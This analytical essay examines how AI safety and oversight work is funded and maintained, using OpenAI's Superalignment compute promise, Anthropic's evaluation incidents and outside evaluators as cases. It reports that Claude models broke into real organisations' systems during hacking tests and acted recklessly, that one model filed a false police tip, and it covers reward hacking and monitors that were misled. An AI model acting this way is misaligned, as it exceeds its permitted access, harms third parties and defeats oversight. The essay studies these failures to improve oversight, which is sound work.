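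Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He later told The New Yorker that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool". OpenAI got that benefit as soon as it announced the promise, while the cost of providing the chips would come later.

### Refused requests and old chips

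Fortune magazine published the first detailed account of the compute the team received, days after the team's leaders left. The article, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), cited six anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They said the team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and that its share never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

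Between the quarterly meetings, researchers at OpenAI could also ask for extra processors, which the company called "flex" compute. The sources said senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals. Others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

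The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. But one source said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Fortune (2024) reported that he had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned the remaining members.

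The New Yorker published a more precise figure in an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which the commentator thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

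William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its main researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Leike and Saunders both said on the record that resources were short, though both were critics of OpenAI by then. The 1% to 2% figure depends on anonymous sources, some of whom may also have spoken to Fortune, so the two articles may not be fully independent.

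### OpenAI's reply and the argument over what it had promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, replied to Leike but did not discuss his team's compute, at least in the parts of their post that Kahn quotes. They thanked him and called for more safety work with each new model and close attention to testing the models then in development. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. This could have helped them, because a safety researcher on a large team may be able to use that team's chips.

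In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would keep its promise. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), also asked what steps the company was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its compute was going to safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding the commitment and had always meant the compute for safety work across the company rather than for one team. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, 2024).

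These statements use the same percentage for different promises:

| Statement | Purpose of the compute | 20% of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by that date | Four years |
| Senators' question, July 2024 | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | AI safety across the company | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years |
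| Altman's post, August 2024 | Safety efforts across the company | "The computing resources" | Not stated |

The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's later reading. In it, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. So Fortune and The New Yorker slightly overstate the promise when they describe it as 20% for the Superalignment team alone.

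However, OpenAI's later version of the promise is too broad. In 2023 the company dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment, and said the new team's work would add to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and prevent misuse. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could include the processors that already screen ChatGPT's conversations for abuse, and might reach 20% without any new spending on superintelligence alignment. The best reading of the promise is that any team could use the compute, but only for superintelligence alignment. OpenAI has not published figures showing that other teams received the rest of it for that work.

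Murati's reported remark is also hard to reconcile with Kwon's letter. If the commitment was never realistic, OpenAI could not have been upholding it in 2024, unless the two executives had different commitments in mind.

### A budget without a schedule or an owner

OpenAI's 2023 promise resembled a ring-fenced budget but lacked most of the features that would have made it work like one, including a yearly schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. The team therefore couldn't plan large experiments around the promise, or show in any quarter that the company was behind.

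OpenAI also published neither the total on which it based the 20% nor a running count of how much compute it had delivered. It has since given some figures for the total. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by its chief financial officer, reports 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. These figures measure electrical power, which is convenient for describing the size of a fleet of chips but poor for comparing old chips with new ones.

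Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The research group's estimates rise from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. On those numbers, OpenAI's 2025 fleet did about 1.8 times as much computing per watt as its 2023 fleet. A safety team on old machines could therefore have 2% of the company's power supply but closer to 1% of its computing. If the company promises a percentage without saying how it will be measured, it can choose the measure that makes the team's share look larger.

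A team's share of compute also depends on which total it is measured against. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training and the other half to serving customers. On that estimate, a team with 1% of all compute would have about 2% of the compute for research and training.

No executive had publicly taken responsibility for releasing the compute. McGrew relayed the refusals, but that did not make him responsible for reaching 20% by 2027. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue for its share, and he stopped working with the team after November 2023. That month, as a board member, he had voted to dismiss Altman, whom the company soon reinstated.

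Five sources said the compute problems worsened after this, but a sixth said they had existed from the beginning. The boardroom dispute may explain much of the shortage if the five are right, and a team with a less embattled leader might have done better. But if the sixth is right, the promise was weak even while the company's chief scientist was defending it. In either case, a budget that depends on one person's influence is insecure, much like Equifax's certificates, which nobody had the job of renewing.

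No one outside OpenAI had the right to inspect its records, so the senators could ask questions but could not check the reply. Proposals for audited compute shares are meant to make such a check possible.

### Why managers had reasons to refuse

Friar calls compute the scarcest resource in AI and writes that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $2 billion in 2023, when it had 0.2 gigawatts of compute. A fifth of that compute corresponds to about $400 million a year in revenue. Giving it up could have lost OpenAI more or less than that, because much of the compute went to research rather than serving customers. But a manager deciding on a request for chips would have known that granting it was expensive.

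It is also unclear whether 25 people could have used so much compute. A fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 equals roughly 20,600 H100s, or more than 800 per team member. Even 5% of the total would have been about 200 each. Reserving this many chips before the researchers had experiments ready would have left some of them idle, and moving compute each quarter to wherever it is most useful is a sensible way to avoid that.

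This defence is weaker for the requests that OpenAI refused. The team asked for compute because it had experiments to run, and its total was far below the promised level. Managers could have stayed flexible by lending the team's unused chips to other teams and returning them when Superalignment needed them. According to the sources, the team instead started with a small allocation and had to ask for more.

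### How even a kept promise could shrink

OpenAI promised a share of what it had secured by July 2023, and its total compute then grew very quickly. For an illustration, call the 2023 stock 100 units. A fifth of it is 20 units, which comes to 5 units a year if the company spreads it evenly over four years. Suppose the company's total compute triples every year:

| Year | Company's total | Share with 5 units a year | Share with 20 units every year |
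|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 300 | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The last column uses the more generous reading, in which the team keeps a fifth of the 2023 machines for the whole period. The team's share of total compute still falls below 1% in the fourth year because the company adds so many new machines.

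OpenAI's actual growth was close to tripling each year. Its electrical capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power quadrupled in each of those years. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's spending. If the total quadrupled every year, a constant 5 units a year would fall from 5% of it to less than 0.1% in the fourth year.

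The promise may have been larger, because the announcement doesn't make clear how much future compute the word "secured" covered. OpenAI may have signed contracts by July 2023 for chips that had not yet arrived, and a fifth of those would count as well. If it had already secured all 400 units of compute it would use in the first two years of the example, the safety share would be 80 units. Spread over four years, that gives the same percentages as the last column.

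Delay makes the promise even easier to keep. If the company gave the team 1 unit in each of the first three years and the other 17 in the fourth, those 17 would take only 0.6% of that year's compute. A company could fall far behind for three years and then catch up using a small share of its compute, but the research would come too late to help with the models it had released in the meantime.

The example also makes it harder to say that OpenAI broke its promise. If its compute was growing steadily at this rate, a team drawing 5 units a year would have had about 5% of the company's total in July 2023 and about 2% by May 2024. The reported 1% to 2% is less than an even schedule would have given for most of that period, but close to it by the end. If the schedule left most of the compute until last, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to deliver it. The reports show convincingly that the team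 got much less than its members expected or a reader of the announcement would have assumed, but they do not prove that OpenAI broke the most literal reading of its promise.

If the company had promised the team 5% of each year's total compute, the team's share would not have shrunk, and its allocation in the example would have grown from 5 units to 135. That may be more than a research team can use, so a company might prefer a smaller percentage, but it would have to decide openly to make that cut.

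### Research compute and upkeep compute

The Superalignment team did research on future systems. Its public plans did not include running the monitors on OpenAI's products, and none of the accounts of its closure mentions an existing tool that stopped working or lost coverage as a result. The case therefore shows how a safety team can lose out when competing for compute, but it is only indirect evidence of how oversight tools decay.

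The team's research still matters for upkeep in the long run, because the team was working on methods that might have replaced obsolete monitors. A shortage of research compute would affect the next generation of monitors before the present one.

Upkeep may be easier to fund than research. A monitor that checks a product can count as part of the cost of serving customers, so its budget may grow with the product. Rerunning known cases after a model release also takes far less compute than training experimental models. But upkeep appeals less to ambitious researchers, and no company has made a public promise about it as prominent as OpenAI's 20%. If managers could refuse compute to a famous team led by the chief scientist, they could presumably also refuse it to a few engineers who wanted to retest an old monitor.

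A fixed amount of compute would be especially unsuitable for monitoring. If AI traffic tripled every year, a monitor with just enough compute to read all of it in the first year could read less than 4% of it in the fourth. Monitors that use less compute or read more selectively could slow this decline, but somebody would have to build and test them.

### Later closures and reorganisations

OpenAI closed or reorganised several other safety teams after Superalignment, but public reports mostly cover staff and management, with little about compute. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that at the end of 2024 the company told her it was dissolving her team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of highly capable AI and how to reduce them. (The article puts the end of Superalignment at the same time,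 but Kahn had reported it in May 2024.) Members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she wanted to do, so she left.

Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, and OpenAI's lawyers asked her about compute in cross-examination. She agreed that commercial AI products needed large amounts of it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" of benefiting humanity. Her testimony was more about the company's priorities than any particular budget.

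In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*; Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Such an executive can move chips to safety work without negotiating with another department, but may also be responsible for finishing the next model. There would then be no separate head of safety to object when training that model takes priority.

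The next dispute was over OpenAI's Preparedness team, whose work is closer to upkeep. The team assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm, and such tests need renewal as models improve. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes the reported move as part of a restructuring. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

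It matters more whether the same people still have the time and compute to update the team's tests than whether the team keeps its name. A company could keep the team but give it too few chips, or spread its members across other groups and fund their work properly. A list of the tests that OpenAI reran for each new model, with the staff and compute used, would be better evidence than either side's description of the organisation chart.

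In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, and OpenAI defended its decision (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). This is not a documented case of OpenAI refusing compute, but losing experienced people can also make tools harder to maintain.

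Altman's comments suggest that OpenAI's approach has changed since 2023. Tech Brew reports that in The New Yorker's article he distanced himself from much of traditional AI safety, but said the company would still run safety projects, or at least "safety-adjacent" ones. That commitment is much looser than the promise of a fifth of its compute, and it would be even harder to check.

Disputes over safety compute at other AI companies are less well documented, but this is only weak evidence that those companies fund the work better. OpenAI published a number that people could compare with what happened, and its former employees have since described its safety teams to the Senate and in court. Critics have no such number for a company that never promises a share of its compute.

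## Anthropic's test environments: failures found months later by a special review

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of a failure in its oversight infrastructure, but very little about what that infrastructure costs. In 2026 the company discovered that several versions of its AI model, Claude, had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests of Claude's hacking ability. The first case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

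An outside partner, Irregular, built the test environments in all four cases. The environments should have had no internet connection, and Claude was told in the instructions for each test that it had none. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left machines in the tests online without either of them knowing.

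### A review that began with another company's incident

Anthropic reviewed the records of its hacking tests because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, halted the tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The review had covered 141,006 test runs when Anthropic published its findings on 30 July.

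The earliest of these three incidents dated from April. Evidence of it had been in the company's records for around three months before a search that took about a day found it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either, so the incidents might have stayed unknown without the review.

Anthropic said the two companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, monitoring the logs during the tests, or reading more of the records afterwards. Most of this is routine work that has to continue for as long as the tests do.

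According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company already monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used automated reviews of only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a weak way to find rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs contained an incident. A random 10% sample of runs would have a 47% chance of including at least one of those six, and a 1% sample would have about a 6% chance. Anthropic did not give the size of its sample.

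An open internet connection is easier to find than a rare action by a model because it is part of the environment and exists before the model does anything, so an engineer can test for it directly. Such a test would have cost much less than reading transcripts. It would also have worked even if nobody suspected a problem, as would the simulated attack that could have exposed Equifax's fault.

### The transcripts that the first search missed

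The July review missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks through the records. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a scan revealed the January incident.

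*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much wider search that Anthropic ran next. It covered about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as the July review, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

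Finding the four known incidents again is a sensible check on the method, but four cases are too few to estimate precisely what share of incidents it catches. A search that catches only half would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude would also never have reviewed an incident that left none of the signs used in the first stage.

The January case is the best argument for regular reviews. If Anthropic had searched all its hacking tests in February, it might have found that incident and checked the partner's other environments before the incidents that began in April. Instead it ran special reviews after outside events, first OpenAI's disclosure and then METR's need for the records. METR's investigation was also a temporary project, with an initial eight-week term that the two sides could extend, unlike the resident staff METR later placed at the company.

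### Checks on training fell behind in the spring

The clearest evidence of insufficient upkeep at Anthropic comes from its training environments. Anthropic trains Claude partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for success. Some tasks have faults that let the model earn the reward without doing the work, a behavior called reward hacking. These faults can affect how a model behaves elsewhere. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where reward hacking was possible, the model became willing to break out of simulated test environments and attack simulated outside systems. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same tests.

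Anthropic had expanded its checks with each generation of model, from a handful of classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to an automated review of every environment. But by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could check them. A person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged, and new faults were appearing faster than staff could remove or repair them.

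Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. They traced the error to several wrong settings and, in the process, found other problems in code that had become messy over time, as Lehman's second law predicts.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and withdrew more than 10% of the environments until their owners had fixed them. Anthropic needed this large one-off repair because continuous upkeep had not kept pace with the work.

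Upkeep was still needed after the repair. Reviewers later dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents but has not shown that they did.

A separate campaign to improve Anthropic's security also began in April. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The incidents were happening in evaluations, which Anthropic acknowledged the campaign had missed, especially those in outside partners' environments.

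### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

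Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was sent (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). The police complained that they had heard nothing for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). It is unclear from the two dates how much of the delay came before Anthropic found the tip and how much came after. This matters for upkeep because better monitoring would shorten only the time it takes to find a failure. Faster reporting needs someone whose job is to contact the people affected.

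A review prompted by one kind of failure can easily miss another. The tip was unrelated to hacking and came five days before Anthropic started its review of hacking tests. The later search of 481 million transcripts included many other kinds of test, but Anthropic reported only that it had found no further incidents as severe as the four intrusions. Anthropic may have missed the tip, left out that set of transcripts, or seen the tip and judged it less serious.

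Anthropic disclosed the tip in October along with other cases from testing and internal use, including some in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases found so far as much less severe than the intrusions, with minimal real-world impact.

### Which changes end and which continue

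Anthropic announced most of its changes on 31 August. In October it also cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), adds that the restriction will last until Anthropic has checked its security and monitoring measures. The main changes divide as follows:

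| Date | Change | Type | Public owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Pause hacking tests and higher-risk training | One-off, mostly over | None needed |
| 31 August | Search recent internal tests for escapes and wrong settings | One-off | None needed |
| 31 August | Move high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation | One-off repair | None named |
| 31 August | Block escape attempts as they happen and alert a person | Continuing duty | None named |
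| 31 August | Monitor most other internal use of AI agents | Continuing duty | None named |
| 31 August | Look for weaknesses in the isolation software | Continuing duty | None named |
| 31 August | Build controls against staff running agents with weaker protections by accident | One-off build that will need upkeep | None named |
| 31 August | Check outside test environments before every evaluation and monitor each run | Continuing duty | The organisation running the test |
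| 9 October | Turn off live internet access in internal evaluations | Temporary restriction | None named |
| 9 October | Change training to make such behaviour less likely | Repair that new models may require again | None named |
| 9 October | Publish more frequent reports on model behaviour | Continuing duty | None named |

Many of the changes go beyond repairing the faults Anthropic had found and create continuing duties. The rules for outside evaluators are the most specific. Before a test, the evaluator should confirm that the environment has no unintended connection, let the model try to escape under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network use, and end the run if the model goes beyond its permitted scope.

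These are also the only duties for which it is publicly clear who is responsible. Anthropic may well have assigned the others internally, since someone has to receive the system's alerts. But outsiders can't tell whether that person has time to investigate the alerts, or who must retune the blocking classifier when a new model behaves differently.

Keeping the internet off is cheaper than maintaining a classifier because it does not depend on recognising new behaviour. But it also prevents some realistic tests, which will give Anthropic a reason to restore access. If it does, its monitoring will matter more.

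### The roadmap removes goals when they are finished

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company hopes that publishing it will push its departments to work together. The list had seven goals in May. By 19 October, Anthropic had completed or broadly achieved three of them and retired one, leaving three.

| Goal | Status on 19 October 2026 | Type |
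|---|---|---|
| Strengthen many areas of security | Due July 2027 | Project whose results need upkeep |
| Automate investigations of attacks by users | Due January 2027 | Project to build a continuing service |
| Keep central records of AI development and have AI analyse them | Due January 2027 | Continuing duty once built |
| Build prototypes of extreme security measures | Broadly achieved | One-off research, with some controls moving into use |
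| Automate attacks on Anthropic's own safeguards to find weaknesses | Completed early | Finished project whose tool needs upkeep |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Completed | One-off |
| Keep training in line with Claude's constitution | Retired, though a duty to update the public text remains | Continuing duty |
| Publish two further policy proposals | New, due December 2026 and January 2027 | One-off |

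Anthropic's public roadmap assigns each goal to an area, such as security or policy, but doesn't list a responsible person or a budget. Anthropic shares a fuller version with its board and full-time employees, and that version may include both.

A list of targets suits project funding better than operating funding. Once Anthropic has built a tool, it removes the goal from the list, and readers can no longer tell whether anyone keeps the tool current. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the company makes a continuing commitment to keep its protections against misuse at least as rigorous as they are now, but this doesn't guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers.

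The retired goal included an ongoing check of a sample of Anthropic's training data for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that other reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later rerun also found nothing. Stopping routine checks is a reasonable way to save staff time and compute, as long as someone repeats the check when training methods change.

The roadmap also shows that safety projects compete for resources. In May Anthropic postponed the first phase of its prototype work from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on general security improvements, which it judged would bring greater safety benefits. The decision may have been right, but it shows that even work with a public deadline can lose staff to something more urgent.

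### Was the delay a budget problem?

Anthropic blames the incidents on failures of operational security and on its models' behaviour. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had acted recklessly to complete their tasks. Anthropic did not blame a shortage of money, staff or compute in its July report or its August account, so any link between the incidents and its budgets is an inference.

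Some evidence supports that inference. Reviewing only a sample of transcripts saves compute, and human review fell short in the spring because there was too little capacity for it. Anthropic also wrote that its security "had to scale with the environment rather than operate at a fixed capacity". It was describing security in general, but the same is true of monitoring.

Anthropic's response suggests that it could have afforded a connection test before each evaluation. It found three incidents within a day of starting to look, and had already moved 150 engineers to security and related work. If each engineer cost $400,000 a year, three months of their time would cost $15 million.

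A mistaken judgement of risk probably explains more than the budget does. Anthropic noted that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. Managers who believed this had little reason to pay for a full review, even if they had the money. Unclear responsibility probably contributed too, because the misunderstanding with Irregular left neither company checking that the connection was closed. A larger safety budget would have helped only if someone had spent part of it on the test environments.

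### Whether cheap AI labour removes the budget problem

AI has made some upkeep far cheaper. If a person needed five minutes per transcript, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed would take about 767,000 hours, or some 450 years of full-time work. If the average transcript had 10,000 tokens, a model at the list price of $8 per million tokens could read them all for about $736,000. Real transcripts may be much longer, but no company would hire enough people to read them all.

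AI can also test safeguards. Anthropic compared an automated system that attacks its biological weapons classifiers with people who had competed for rewards by finding weaknesses. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human result in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions took weeks or months. A company could plausibly afford to repeat such a test for every new model.

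If AI agents can cheaply review records, find weaknesses and repair code, upkeep may soon cost so little that it won't need a protected budget. This is a serious objection to the idea that oversight tools decay for lack of operating money.

OpenAI's figures support this for some tasks more than others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code that serves models to users. Monitoring a training run mostly means noticing when something goes wrong. Connecting an AI monitor to a changed product is probably closer to writing serving code, so the agents may be weakest at an essential part of upkeep.

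The savings depend on how long it takes to check the agents' work. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the engineer redoes every failure. At a 79% success rate, the average task takes 1.13 hours of the engineer's time, a saving of 62%. At 25%, it takes 2.75 hours, a saving of 8%. If checking takes 45 minutes, there is no saving at 25%. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their overall success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, from 23% to 46%, so these rates may soon be out of date.

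Checking will still be necessary even if success rates rise, because AI reviewers can make mistakes that nobody notices. Anthropic's agentic search missed the transcripts that contained the January incident. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents from its July report, the new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But new monitors that review transcripts afterwards missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated misled them. A company that uses one AI model to review another still needs people who can tell when both models are wrong.

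Repairs have a similar limit. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude developed methods for correcting alignment failures, but the researchers could reject a method only for damage they had decided in advance to measure. They noted that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. Someone has to find these failures and build a test for them before an agent can show it has fixed them.

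Cheaper AI labour also increases the amount of work to oversee. Anthropic had automated much of its review of training environments, but the review fell behind because the company was creating environments faster and people still had to decide the flagged cases. If agents halve the cost of each check while the number of checks triples, total spending rises by half.

The agents' labour also costs money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An oversight team that relies on agents would spend less on salaries and more on compute, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled to get.

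Human review could still be affordable. Checking one in every thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, at five minutes each, would take one person about 770 hours, or a little under half a year. A random sample of this size would measure false alarms well but would probably miss very rare failures, so the reviewer would also need to test the AI on known examples. The company would have to assign someone this job, keep their time free for it after the special review ended, and pay for the compute to rerun the search.

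## Government institutes and outside evaluators: grants, standing teams and resident staff

An outside evaluator tests a company's AI systems without working for the company. Some are funded by research grants and others by government budgets, and since the autumn of 2026 a few have worked inside the companies they assess. These arrangements affect how long evaluators keep the staff, computing power and model access they need to update their tests.

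### How twelve African projects got their resources

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) compared AI evaluations that concerned African languages, institutions, users or settings. They searched academic databases, policy reports and public code for work done between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects that evaluated something identifiable and had adequate documentation. Ten of these tested AI models, and the other two were a critique of a medical test and a review of AI in universities.

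Three researchers separately judged who designed each evaluation and who controlled its infrastructure, meaning the compute, data, funding and access to models. They then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Evaluators counted as controlling the infrastructure if they held it for the whole funded period and no provider could take it back at will. A foundation's grant therefore counted as the evaluators' own resource. Free credits from a technology company counted as giving them partial control, because the company could withdraw the credits.

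These are the results for seven of the projects:

| Project | Source of compute | African control of infrastructure | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, speech recognition | Hewlett Foundation grant | Yes | High |
| SAfriSenti, sentiment in tweets | University computers and paid cloud services | Yes | High |
| Lelapa AI, a small language model | Microsoft credits | Partial | Partial |
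| AfroBench, 64 languages | Google and OpenAI credits | No | Partial |
| IrokoBench, 17 languages | Five short-term sources | No | Partial |
| Uhura, science and truthfulness | Companies' online services, with OpenAI credits | No | Partial |
| Kenya's AI Safety Institute, tests of AI agents | Singapore's testing platform | No | Minimal |

Only the two teams that controlled both the design and the infrastructure reached high independence. The paper acknowledges that this result follows partly from its definitions, because it counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The researchers also applied their rule on credits unevenly. Lelapa and AfroBench both ran on credits, but the researchers classed only Lelapa as having partial control, perhaps because its venture funding would partly protect it if Microsoft withdrew.

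A bigger limitation for questions of upkeep is that the coding records who controls a team's resources while the money lasts, but not whether the funding will continue. Sunbird gets the top rating for independence even though its work depends on a foundation renewing a grant.

Adan's group concludes that project funding can pay for a good single evaluation but is poorly suited to maintaining standing capacity. None of the twelve projects documented having all three of dedicated compute, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. A permanent team can retest a model after every update and learn how people in the region use it.

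Staff may be harder to keep than computing power. Sunbird used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which would cost $60 at $3 an hour. Another of the twelve projects, a Spanish study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, needed only one ordinary graphics card. SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and relied on volunteers to label tweets, which limited its size.

Having several funders does not necessarily secure a tool's future, as IrokoBench shows. It had five supporters, but each offered a short-term grant or credits for a particular purpose. The team had to apply to each one separately, and Oracle's computing credits could not replace OpenAI's if OpenAI stopped giving access to its models. None of the programmes that supported the African projects offered long-term access that renewed automatically. The AfroBench team responded by producing a smaller version of its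 test that others could run more cheaply.

The study did not follow the tests after publication to see which ones went out of date, and its African sample had no evaluators with secure long-term resources for comparison. A search of research papers will also mostly find projects, because that is what researchers write papers about. The claim that all twelve relied on time-limited resources seems slightly too strong, since SAfriSenti's university computers may have remained available afterwards. The case against project funding rests more on reasoning about what standing teams need than on the twelve outcomes.

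### Kenya's permanent team without documented compute

Kenya's AI Safety Institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but the public record shows no dedicated compute. It has taken part in two tests run by an international network of government institutes. In February 2025 its staff assessed AI models' answers in Kiswahili. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform and led the scoring and analysis.

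In the July exercise, the AI models used to score the results disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. In most risk categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili. But to rerun the tasks on a newer model, they would have to ask Singapore or find another host, unless they have compute that the records do not mention.

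Kenya may have agreed to this division of work. Canada, a much richer country, also has no record of running the models in these exercises, and Adan and colleagues warn that official reports may leave out some of what participants did. If Kenya does lack compute, providing it may be fairly cheap. Testing AI agents takes more computing than Sunbird's study did, but the institute already has the permanent staff that grant-funded projects struggle to keep.

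### The UK institute's four-year budget

The UK AI Security Institute has staff, compute and several years of planned funding. By the spring of 2026, it had grown to more than 100 technical staff and tested over 30 advanced models (DSIT, 2026). The institute reports priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

DSIT (2025) gave the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and planned £60 million a year from then until March 2030. It described the money as enough "to maintain current operations", which makes it close to operating funding.

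The annual figure falls by 9% and then stays level while prices rise. With inflation of 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy about as much as £56.5 million does in 2026/27. The institute's work will probably grow, because harder tests of more capable models take more time and compute. On this plan, the institute would have to become more efficient or choose which tests to stop renewing.

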